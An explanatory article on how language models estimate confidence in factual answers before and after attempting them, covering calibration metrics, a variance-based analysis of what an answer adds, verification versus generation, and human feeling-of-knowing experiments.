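# Judging whether one knows an answer before and after trying to recall it

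## The two judgments and how they are scored

A language model is a program that continues text. People often use one to answer factual questions from what it learned in training, without looking anything up, and some of its answers are wrong. Confidence estimation assigns a number, usually between 0 and 1, to the chance that the model is right. This can be done before the model answers, using only the question, or after it has produced an answer. Psychologists have made the same distinction for decades in studies of human memory, where a person may feel sure of knowing a name they cannot recall.

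*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Anyone with access to a model can ask three things about this question.

For a *question-only judgment*, the model estimates whether it can answer a question before trying. In *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), the model receives the question with an instruction not to solve it, and returns a likelihood of success from 0 to 100%. For an *answer-conditioned judgment*, the model first answers the question normally. A new prompt then presents the question with that answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. *Sample agreement* requires no self-assessment. The model receives the bare question ten separate times, and the score is the share of replies that mean the same thing. If eight replies name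 Oasis and two name another band, the sample agreement is 0.8, even if Oasis is wrong.

Papers use different names for these judgments. Kale borrows "feeling of knowing" for the question-only judgment and "judgement of learning" for the answer-conditioned one. In psychology, however, a judgement of learning is a person's prediction of their own future memory performance (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*).

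The two judgments also have different targets, which *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) expresses as conditional probabilities. The question-only judgment estimates P(correct | question), taken over all the answers the model might give. The answer-conditioned judgment estimates P(correct | question, reasoning, answer) for the one answer it did give. Suppose the model gets the Boardwalk question right in seven attempts out of ten. Its *success rate* on the question is 0.7, which is also the best possible question-only judgment. A perfect answer-conditioned judgment would be 1 on the seven correct attempts and 0 on the three incorrect ones.

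### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Picking a token at random in proportion to these probabilities is called *sampling*.

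*Temperature* is a setting that changes the token probabilities before the program picks a token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the first token of the Boardwalk answer has probability 0.6 for Oasis and 0.3 and 0.1 for two other bands. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model always picks the most likely token when the temperature is near zero, and that all tokens become equally likely at very high temperatures. Because the model conditions on its own text, one unlucky first token can lead it to name the wrong band.

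A model's answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts varied because server load determines how many requests are handled together, which changes the order in which the chips add numbers and therefore the rounding. With code that keeps that order constant, all thousand texts were identical. The two birthplaces do not contradict each other, so sample agreement has to compare meanings rather than wording.

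### Stored, retrieved, familiar

"Know" can mean that a fact is stored in the model, that the model can retrieve it on this attempt, or merely that the question looks familiar.

Calderon and colleagues separated storage from retrieval by testing each fact in two ways. They count a fact as stored ("encoded", in their term) if the model can complete the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, or can answer a question placed at the end of that passage. They count it as known if the model can answer four questions without the passage, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. Each test requires more than half of the gradable replies to be correct. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, with eight replies to each question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly and 11–12% even after reasoning first.

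The Boardwalk question is one of the backwards kind. A model may name the club when given the band and fail to name the band when given the club. But when the same backwards questions came as multiple choice, none of the 13 models found them clearly harder than the forward ones, and nine found them easier. So the link is in there, and the model can pick the answer out on sight. (Multiple choice also lets a model eliminate options, so it is a generous test.)

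Retrieval succeeds or fails on each attempt. With sampling on, a model may recall a stored fact in six of ten attempts, and the success rate is that fraction.

Familiarity with a name is only loosely tied to knowing the answer, since a model can recognise a band and still have no idea where it first played. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, could tell real names from invented ones by reading a model's internal states before it answered. Stated confidence seems to partly reflect this recognition. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports multiple-choice tests in which average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the models picked an obscure name or a famous one, while accuracy fell from 45% on the obscure picks to 3% on the famous ones.

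The effect differs by model. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the confidence of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correlated at 0.31 with the fame of the subject of the question and at only 0.21 with whether the model had the particular fact. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.39. Among the items where the models were least certain, fame did not predict confidence, but whether the model had the fact still explained about 2% of the variation.

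### Four ways to read a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) presents the question with the model's full response, asks for a score from 0 to 100 and divides by 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. This method needs only text, so it works on any commercial model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that it depends on the phrasing of the prompt and mixes up whether the model is uncertain with whether it expresses the uncertainty well. However, the model doesn't necessarily make up the number when asked. In Gemma 3 27B, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced it to an evaluation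 that forms while the model writes its answer.

A second way is to use the *probability of a token*. The prompt gives a proposed answer and the options A for true and B for false, and the researcher reads the probability of A, regardless of which letter the model writes. This is P(True), from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Each letter can be written in several ways, so *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) collects the scores for upper and lower case, with and without a leading space or brackets, and keeps the highest for each letter. Asking "can you answer this?" and reading the probability of "yes" gives a question-only judgment. Both versions require token scores, which some commercial services withhold.

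A *probe* is a small classifier that takes in the model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes while it processes text. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, which Kale (2026) wrote before *Beyond Calibration*, takes the activations h at the last token and learns weights w and an offset b from questions with known outcomes. The probe's confidence is σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Applying the probe at the end of a question-only prompt gives a question-only judgment, and applying it after the answer gives an answer-conditioned one. A similar early measure is P(IK), for "probability that I know", which Kadavath and colleagues got by training a classifier on top of the model to predict from the question alone whether its sampled answers would be correct.

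The remaining method, *sample agreement*, requires several full answers. These methods can give different readings for the same answer. On 50 hard science questions, with the small model GPT-4.1 mini, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With 50 questions, those differences are within the noise, and none of the correlations is strong.

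### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten invented questions and gets six right. The table gives three sets of confidence scores for those ten answers.

| Question | Answer | Flat | Coarse | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
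| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.291 |

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. With perfect calibration, nine in ten answers given confidence 0.9 are right. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. In the Coarse column, four of the five answers at 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.1, and two of the five at 0.4 are right, a gap of zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is half of 0.1, or 0.05.

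*Discrimination*, which psychologists call sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is summarized by *AUROC*, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes as the proportion of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the Coarse column, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Only the order of the scores matters, so subtracting 0.3 from every Inflated score leaves its AUROC at a perfect 1.

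The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and it depends on both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the Coarse column, the uncertainty is 0.24, which depends only on the six-in-ten accuracy. Resolution subtracts 0.04 because the scores separate a more accurate group from a less accurate one, and the miscalibration at 0.9 adds 0.005, giving a Brier score of 0.205.

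Every score in the Flat column equals the average accuracy, so the ECE is exactly zero. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is at chance and the scores can't help identify wrong answers. Anyone who reports only ECE can get an excellent figure this way. This can also happen by accident. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a database-query agent whose first confidence formula gave most answers the same score. The standard calibration step then reduced the scores to a constant, which couldn't rank the answers, so a new formula was needed.

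ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. For the same answers, the Inflated column has an ECE of 0.37 with ten bins of equal width but 0.31 with five, because 0.85 and 0.95 then fall in the same bin. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* smooths the data instead. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

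The score also depends on what counts as the outcome. If a question-only judgment is scored against a single sampled answer, even a perfect judgment is penalized for the randomness of sampling. For example, a confidence of 0.5 on a question with a success rate of 0.5 always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Scored against the success rate, the same judgment has no error. Finlay and colleagues train each judgment on its own target. Kale scores both against one answer at temperature zero, where sampling adds little randomness.

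Developers rarely publish any of these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### What the timing decides

A system can use a confidence score to decide whether to answer, decline, look something up, or pass the question to a larger model or a person. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score when p − 3(1 − p) is above zero, which means p is above 0.75. With that threshold, the system declines every question using the Flat scores, for 0 points. It answers five using the Coarse scores, for +1, and all ten using the Inflated scores, for −6. But the Inflated scores are the easiest to fix. Raising the threshold to 0.9, based on past results, brings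 their total to +6. No threshold improves the result for the Flat scores.

A question-only judgment can guide that choice before the model starts on an answer. An answer-conditioned judgment comes too late to save the computation used to produce the answer, but it can still keep a bad answer from reaching anyone. The saving is larger when the model reasons at length. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning first, so a person or system has to decide from the question alone when the extra computation is worthwhile.

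A similar choice arises when a system can look things up. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tests a policy that answers each question from the model's memory, sends it to a document search, or declines it. Declining is an option because a confident wrong answer does more harm than no answer when no person can take over. A low confidence score does not show whether to search or decline, though. A search may help if the model lacks the fact, but it will not resolve an ambiguous question, for which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining.

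A system usually attempts a question before passing it on. The database agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* hands over to a larger model when the confidence in a finished answer falls below a threshold, or when the first attempt yields nothing usable. Only the second trigger was worthwhile, because the agent lost more by declining too often than by answering wrongly.

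## What an attempt to answer can add, in theory

Once a model has written an answer, a judge can use that answer as well as the question. The judge is whatever produces the confidence score, which may be the same model, a probe or a formula. Probability theory limits how much the answer can improve the score, and in some cases the answer cannot improve it at all.

### The two targets

A judgment based only on the question tries to estimate the success rate, q. To estimate q from actual answers, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, draw several answers from a model with fixed settings, mark each one 1 if correct and 0 if not, and take the average. This average is right in expectation, but with ten answers and a true rate of 0.6, it is typically off by about 0.15. Marking also requires the correct answer, so researchers can't estimate q this way for questions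 whose answers they don't have.

The success rate depends on the model's settings as well as on the question. In the earlier temperature example, a lower temperature made Oasis a more likely first token, which changed the correct question-only forecast even though the model's stored knowledge was the same. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid this by generating one answer at temperature zero and counting the question as within the model's knowledge if that answer is right, so their q is always 0 or 1. They chose this rule because it takes little compute and is reproducible, and they accept that other ways of picking tokens might produce a better answer.

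The other target, r, is the probability that one particular answer is right, so each answer the model might give has its own r. q is the average of r over those answers, weighted by how often the model gives each one.

The probabilities q and r both depend on what the judge can see. Oasis is the right answer to the Boardwalk question, so a judge who knows the truth would set r to 1 for Oasis and 0 for every other band. A judge who doesn't know can only go by how often similar answers to similar questions turn out to be right. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, build their whole analysis on this point. In their account, a forecast is calibrated relative to some level of information, and a forecaster with more information can be equally calibrated and much more useful.

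### Deriving the gain

A judge who sees only the question gives a confidence f that the answer will be right. If the answer is right with probability q, the judge's expected Brier score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². This is smallest when f equals q, where it is q(1 − q), the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. By the same argument, the best expected score for a judge who also sees the answer is r(1 − r), where r is the probability that the answer is right given both the question and the answer.

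The law of total variance connects these. It splits the variance of an outcome into the part that remains, on average, after you learn something and the part that learning it explains. For one question, averaging over the answers the model might give:

q(1 − q) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r

Averaging over all the questions then gives the result:

best question-only Brier score − best answer-conditioned Brier score = average variance of r within a question

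Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove this for any two levels of information where one includes the other. An earlier paper, *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), suggests the name "information gap loss" for the difference. Because a variance can't be negative, seeing the answer never worsens an ideal judge's expected score. The same split holds for the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With that score, the gain is the mutual information between the answer and its correctness.

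Suppose a model gives answers X and Y equally often. Answers like X are right 90% of the time and answers like Y 10% of the time. The best forecast from the question alone is 0.5, which scores 0.25. A judge who sees the answer says 0.9 or 0.1 and scores 0.09. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of r, since r is always 0.4 from its average. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not show this difference, just as it did not for the Flat scores earlier.

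The gain is zero when r is the same for every answer the model might give. This happens when the model always gives the same answer, when its possible answers are all right or all wrong, or when they vary but the judge can't tell good ones from bad. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. They got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If the model has no idea of the date, every date it might give has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so seeing "15 June" gives the judge no reason to change its estimate.

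Everything above assumes an ideal judge. A real judge's Brier score is the best possible score plus the average squared distance between its confidence and r. In the X and Y case, a judge that sees the answer but still says 0.5 is off by 0.4 every time, which worsens its score by 0.16 and exactly cancels the gain from seeing the answer. A judge with larger errors than that would have scored better without looking.

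A confidence score given after an answer can still depend only on the question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which every answer to an easy question gets 0.95 and every answer to a hard question gets 0.05. Such scores can help decide which questions to trust the model on, but they can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

The usual way of computing AUROC hides this. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For one question, nine answers are right, and all ten get a score of 1. For the other, one answer is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, which is chance.

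Their measurements on real models show a milder version of the same pattern. They scored five open models' answers to competition maths and graduate-level science questions by how strongly the model favoured its top token over its twentieth, averaged over the response. A right answer outscored a wrong answer to a different question 80% of the time, but outscored a wrong answer to the same question only 58% of the time. This score is a by-product of generation, so it may understate how well a model could judge its answers if asked directly. About 99% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions, so the 58% barely affected the pooled AUROC, which was 0.80. Any comparison of judgments made before and after an answer should therefore test whether the later judgment separates right from wrong answers to the same question, which a high pooled AUROC does not show.

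### A model that answers A, B or C

Sample agreement gives each answer its own confidence, equal to how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The table compares sample agreement with the best question-only forecast, which is how often the model gives the correct answer. Lower scores are better.

| Correct answer | Best question-only forecast | Its Brier score | Brier score of the frequency rule |
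|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.124 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.364 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.324 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 0.244 |

If A is right, the frequency rule gives it a confidence of 0.6 when it should get 1. The attempt produces A 60% of the time, so A adds 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096 to the score. The wrong answers B and C get 0.3 and 0.1 and add 0.027 and 0.001. The total is 0.124, about half the question-only score. The rule also ranks the answers perfectly, since A is the only right answer and has the highest confidence.

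If B is right, the most common answer is wrong and gets the highest confidence. That answer alone adds 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.216 to the score, which is already worse than the question-only score of 0.21, and B and C bring the total to 0.364. A right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one only when the wrong one is C, so the AUROC within this question is 1/7, far below chance.

Agreement measures which answer the model favours, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. The frequencies alone can't be used to tell which case applies. In this example, the frequency rule gains 0.116 when A is right and loses 0.154 when B is right. If those were the only two possibilities, A would have to be right on at least 57% of such questions for the rule to beat the question-only forecast on average.

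This comparison slightly understates the value of agreement, because the question-only forecasts in the table are unrealistically good. A judge would need to know which answer is correct to forecast 0.6 when A is right and 0.3 when B is right. Suppose instead that there are many questions with this 60/30/10 pattern, that the judge can't tell them apart, and that A is right on 60% of them, B on 30% and C on 10%. The overall success rate is then 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The best question-only forecast is 0.46 every time, which scores 0.248, while the frequency rule scores 0.216. The difference of 0.032 equals the variance of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 around 0.46, weighted by how often each occurs, so the formula holds. The frequencies here are the true values of r. This fails when the model's most frequent answer is wrong more often than its frequency implies, for example because many websites repeat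 the same mistake.

A more accurate confidence score doesn't necessarily fix this if the system takes a vote. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, four of five responses give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. The right response gets a certainty of 2 and the wrong ones get 1 each, so the scores rank the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

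### When the answer is fixed in advance

At temperature zero, on software that rounds the same way every time, the question and the model determine the answer. Only one answer is possible, so r can't vary and the formula gives a gain of zero. Anyone with the question and the model's weights could run the model to get the answer, so in principle seeing it gives them no information they couldn't have worked out.

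Sampling changes this less than it might seem to. The random draw has no connection to the truth about bands or birthdays, so it is no evidence that the drawn candidate is right. It settles which of the model's candidates is being judged, and the gain in the A/B/C example comes from knowing that. Li and colleagues work with medical cases in which the model may or may not have the laboratory results. A new result is evidence from outside the model and can raise the success rate itself, but an answer that the model has written from memory can't add a fact that was missing from its memory.

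Even at temperature zero, where the question determines the answer, attempting an answer can still improve the judgment in practice, because a model judging from the question alone hasn't worked out the answer yet. It has only a rough impression, and many different questions give the same impression. Suppose 100 questions look equally familiar to the model, and it will answer 60 of them correctly. The best it can do is give each a probability of 0.6, for a mean squared error of 0.24. Now suppose it answers them. Fifty answers look solid, and 45 of those are right. The other 50 look shaky, and 15 of those are right. Giving the solid answers 0.9 and the shaky ones 0.3 lowers the error to 0.15.

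A model asked whether it can work out 4,817 × 392 in its head can only estimate how often it gets products of that size right. If it then writes 1,888,266, the answer is easy to reject, because 7 × 2 is 14 and so the last digit has to be 4. That mistake was already implicit in the question and the weights before the attempt.

At temperature zero, any gain from seeing an attempted answer comes from computation that the question-only judge didn't do. A question-only judge could close the gap by privately answering the question first, but then it would also be judging after an attempt. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this account, though they used sampled answers. The first thousand or so tokens of a response were about as useful as the full text for predicting which questions a model was likely to get right. Short openings were close to useless for telling right responses from wrong ones to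 the same question, and most of the information that distinguished them came near the end.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People often assume that checking an answer is easier than coming up with one. If so, a judgment that takes an attempted answer into account should have a built-in advantage over one made before the attempt. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) explicitly assumes in its theory that checking is easier, and supports this by noting that most people believe P ≠ NP.

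P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, which is trivial for a computer. The question is still open. A proof that P ≠ NP would only concern problems like this one, where a proposed solution can be tested against fully stated rules, so it would not apply to a question like "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?", which has no such rules.

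Even among problems with clear rules, how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one varies. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that a finished Sudoku is trivial to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other arithmetic is easier to check. It takes a while to find the two primes that multiply to 8,633, but only one multiplication to confirm that 89 and 97 do. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

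Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the idea on 37 open models, all now old, and nine kinds of task. One model answers, then the same model or another one labels the answer correct or incorrect. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers labelled correct minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers labelled correct are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were larger on school and competition maths, Sudoku and 3SAT (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) than on tests of science, social science and common-sense knowledge. Their explanation is that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

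They also describe 3SAT as needing exponential time to solve, which is out of date. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), slightly more slowly than exponentially. Checking a proposed solution is still enormously faster, so their comparison still holds.

When a model checked its own answers, however, the gains were small on every task, including the puzzles. Lu and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already done their checking while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If so, the checking had already improved the answers, and a separate judgment could add little.

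In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models wrote solutions to very hard maths problems and then judged each step of their own work. They consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had got right. This is only weak evidence in favour of checking, because a model could match the share it got right by approving every step, and if only 20% of its steps were right, it could score 80% by rejecting every step.

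Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that producing true statements is harder than judging them. To avoid writing false statements, a model in effect has to decide whether each statement it might write is valid. The paper turns any model into a validity test that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test is run on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. Leaving aside small correction terms, the model's own error rate must be at least twice the test's, so if the test is wrong 10% of the time, the model writes something false at least 20% of the time.

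That bound doesn't help much with judging a model's own answers because it concerns random errors. The wrong answers a model gives are the ones it found most plausible, which are harder to catch. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, no pattern makes one answer look more valid than another, so a model that never learned the date can neither produce it nor recognise it.

For some facts, a model can check its guess. A model that can't recall which band first played at the Boardwalk may still guess Oasis. If it then answers "the Boardwalk" when prompted for where Oasis first played, that would be good support for the guess. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often picked out answers to backwards questions from a list when they couldn't produce them unaided. The candidate answer can cue a fact that the question alone didn't, but only if the model has stored that fact.

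## Experiments on people: feeling of knowing and confidence after recall

Someone who can't name the band that first played at the Boardwalk may still feel sure they would recognise the name. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether such feelings are accurate, with 22 people in one experiment and 16 in another. Participants tried to recall the answers to questions, predicted whether they would recognise each answer they couldn't recall, and then took a recognition test. In an example of such a test from Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the options for a question about the solar system are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart's participants predicted both their successes and their failures fairly accurately. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, reviewed the many later studies and found the feeling more accurate than chance but far from perfect.

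After failing to recall an answer, Hart's participants predicted whether they would recognize it. The original feeling of knowing is therefore not quite a question-only judgment, because the person has also experienced the failed search. Other psychologists later asked for the judgment within the first second after the question appeared.

Hart explained the result by proposing a memory monitor that detects whether an answer is in storage, separately from the process that fetches it. Koriat compares this to the directory on a computer disk, which lists file names so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from long searches for things they never learned. It would also work when a wrong answer came to mind, because it would still detect the right one. The main alternative explanation is that people have no such monitor and infer from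 clues that they probably know the answer. Psychologists have mostly studied two clues: how familiar the question seems, and how much comes to mind during the search.

### Familiarity with the question

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27 and repeated some of them often enough for people to learn the answers. Participants had 850 milliseconds after each problem appeared to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was meant to be too short for recalling the answer first. Those who chose to retrieve had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals earned far more money, so people had a reason to choose retrieval whenever they thought they could do it.

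People usually chose correctly. But some problems reused a familiar pair of numbers with a different operator, so that the numbers had to be added instead of multiplied. Participants had not learned the answers to these problems, yet they were just as likely to think they knew them as they were with the original problems. Across the experiments, how often people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their feeling of knowing better than whether they knew the answer.

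A reasonable objection is that someone who mistakes the swapped problem for the original may partly recall the original's answer, so the feeling would come from recalling a wrong answer rather than from familiarity. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, designed an experiment to rule this out. Twenty-five students saw a stream of problems, a quarter of which were special. On five of every seven showings of a special problem, the screen went blank as soon as the student had chosen whether to recall or calculate, so the student did not work out an answer. The problem became familiar while its answer stayed weakly learned. If the quick choice depended on partly recalling an answer, students should have kept choosing to calculate these problems. Instead, their choices followed the problem's familiarity, and a second experiment had the same result when students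 had seen the problems 24 hours earlier.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found that the feeling of knowing and recall can each change without the other. Participants learned pairs of words, and the first word of each pair later served as the cue for the second. Before learning the pairs, they rated half of the cue words for pleasantness, which made those words more familiar. This raised the feeling of knowing but had no effect on recall. For some pairs, participants had to generate the second word instead of reading it, which improved recall without affecting the feeling of knowing.

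A third experiment used general-knowledge questions and primed people after their first attempt at recall. Exposure to either the cue or the answer raised the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe attributed this to problems with the design, and when they corrected these in a fourth experiment, only the cue had an effect. That favours familiarity, though the evidence is a single corrected experiment that conflicts with the uncorrected one.

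### What comes to mind during the search

Koriat proposed that people judge whether they know an answer by what comes to mind when they search their memory, such as part of a name, a related fact or a candidate answer. In this account, people can't tell directly whether this material is correct, so they go by how much comes to mind and how easily.

To test this, Koriat gave 30 students at the University of Haifa strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, to memorise. Each string appeared for one second. The students then named the ink colours of words for 18 seconds, to stop them rehearsing, and reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled the points for that string, which discouraged guessing. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and took that test.

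| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean feeling of knowing (0–100) | 17.9 | 20.8 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 87.6 |
| Correct recognition (%) | 11.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 69.7 | 90.0 |

Students who reported no letters were right about 12.5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among eight options. Both rows rise with the number of letters reported, so that number is a good guide to recognition.

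However, correct and wrong letters had different effects. Koriat compared strings with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. With more wrong letters, the feeling of knowing was stronger in 19 of 20 comparisons, and recognition was worse in 15 of 19, leaving out one tie. The feeling of knowing averaged 90 in the two cases where a student reported four wrong letters. Both times, the student had reported the whole string from the previous trial.

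The feeling of knowing is usually accurate because a stored answer is much more likely to bring up correct fragments than wrong ones. Nearly 89% of the letters the students reported were correct. The amount that comes to mind is therefore normally a fair sign that the person has stored the answer. Koriat infers that the accuracy of the feeling should depend on the share of correct answers among those that come to mind, not on how hard the test is.

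Suppose a person predicts they will answer a question correctly if any answer comes to mind and fail if none does. On one test of 100 questions, an answer comes to mind for 30, and 27 of those are right. On another, an answer comes to mind for 80, and 40 of those are right. If the same answers come to mind later, the predictions are correct for 97 questions on the first test (27 right answers and 70 blanks) but only 60 on the second (40 right answers and 20 blanks), even though the person gets more answers right on the second.

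Koriat also objects to the standard procedure, in which the experimenter asks about the feeling of knowing only when recall fails, because the question reveals that the answer was wrong. For example, a participant asked for the tiny principality between France and Spain might be torn between "Andorra" and "Liechtenstein" and say "Liechtenstein". When the experimenter then asks about the feeling of knowing, the participant can be nearly certain of recognising the right answer. Koriat's experiment avoided this by collecting a judgment every time, including after full recall.

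The procedure also lumps together people who had no answer and people who had a wrong one. Nelson and colleagues found that when people offered no answer, a stronger feeling of knowing went with a longer search before giving up, but when they guessed wrongly, this relationship was absent or reversed. This makes sense if people who already have a possible answer in mind have little reason to keep searching.

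In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995), Koriat extended the idea from letter strings to general knowledge. Questions that tended to bring some answer to mind produced a stronger feeling of knowing, whether or not people later recognised the correct answer.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, argue that familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early, and that what comes to mind affects it later, but only if the question is familiar enough for the person to start searching. Someone who has never heard of the Boardwalk gives up immediately. If someone who knows Manchester's music scene searches and several local bands come to mind, their feeling of knowing rises even if none of the bands is Oasis. This would explain why results from arithmetic problems with an 850-millisecond deadline support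 the familiarity account, while results from letter strings with unlimited reporting time support the account based on retrieved fragments. Both accounts predict false confidence about well-known topics, and researchers have since tested both accounts on language models by changing what a model recognises or knows.

### Judging before and after the response

Experiments that ask for both kinds of judgment on the same task are recent. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave people 20 seconds to work on an anagram, then showed them a word for about a third of a second and asked whether it was the solution. Half of the words were correct, and the rest differed from the solution by only a letter or two, so they were hard to reject.

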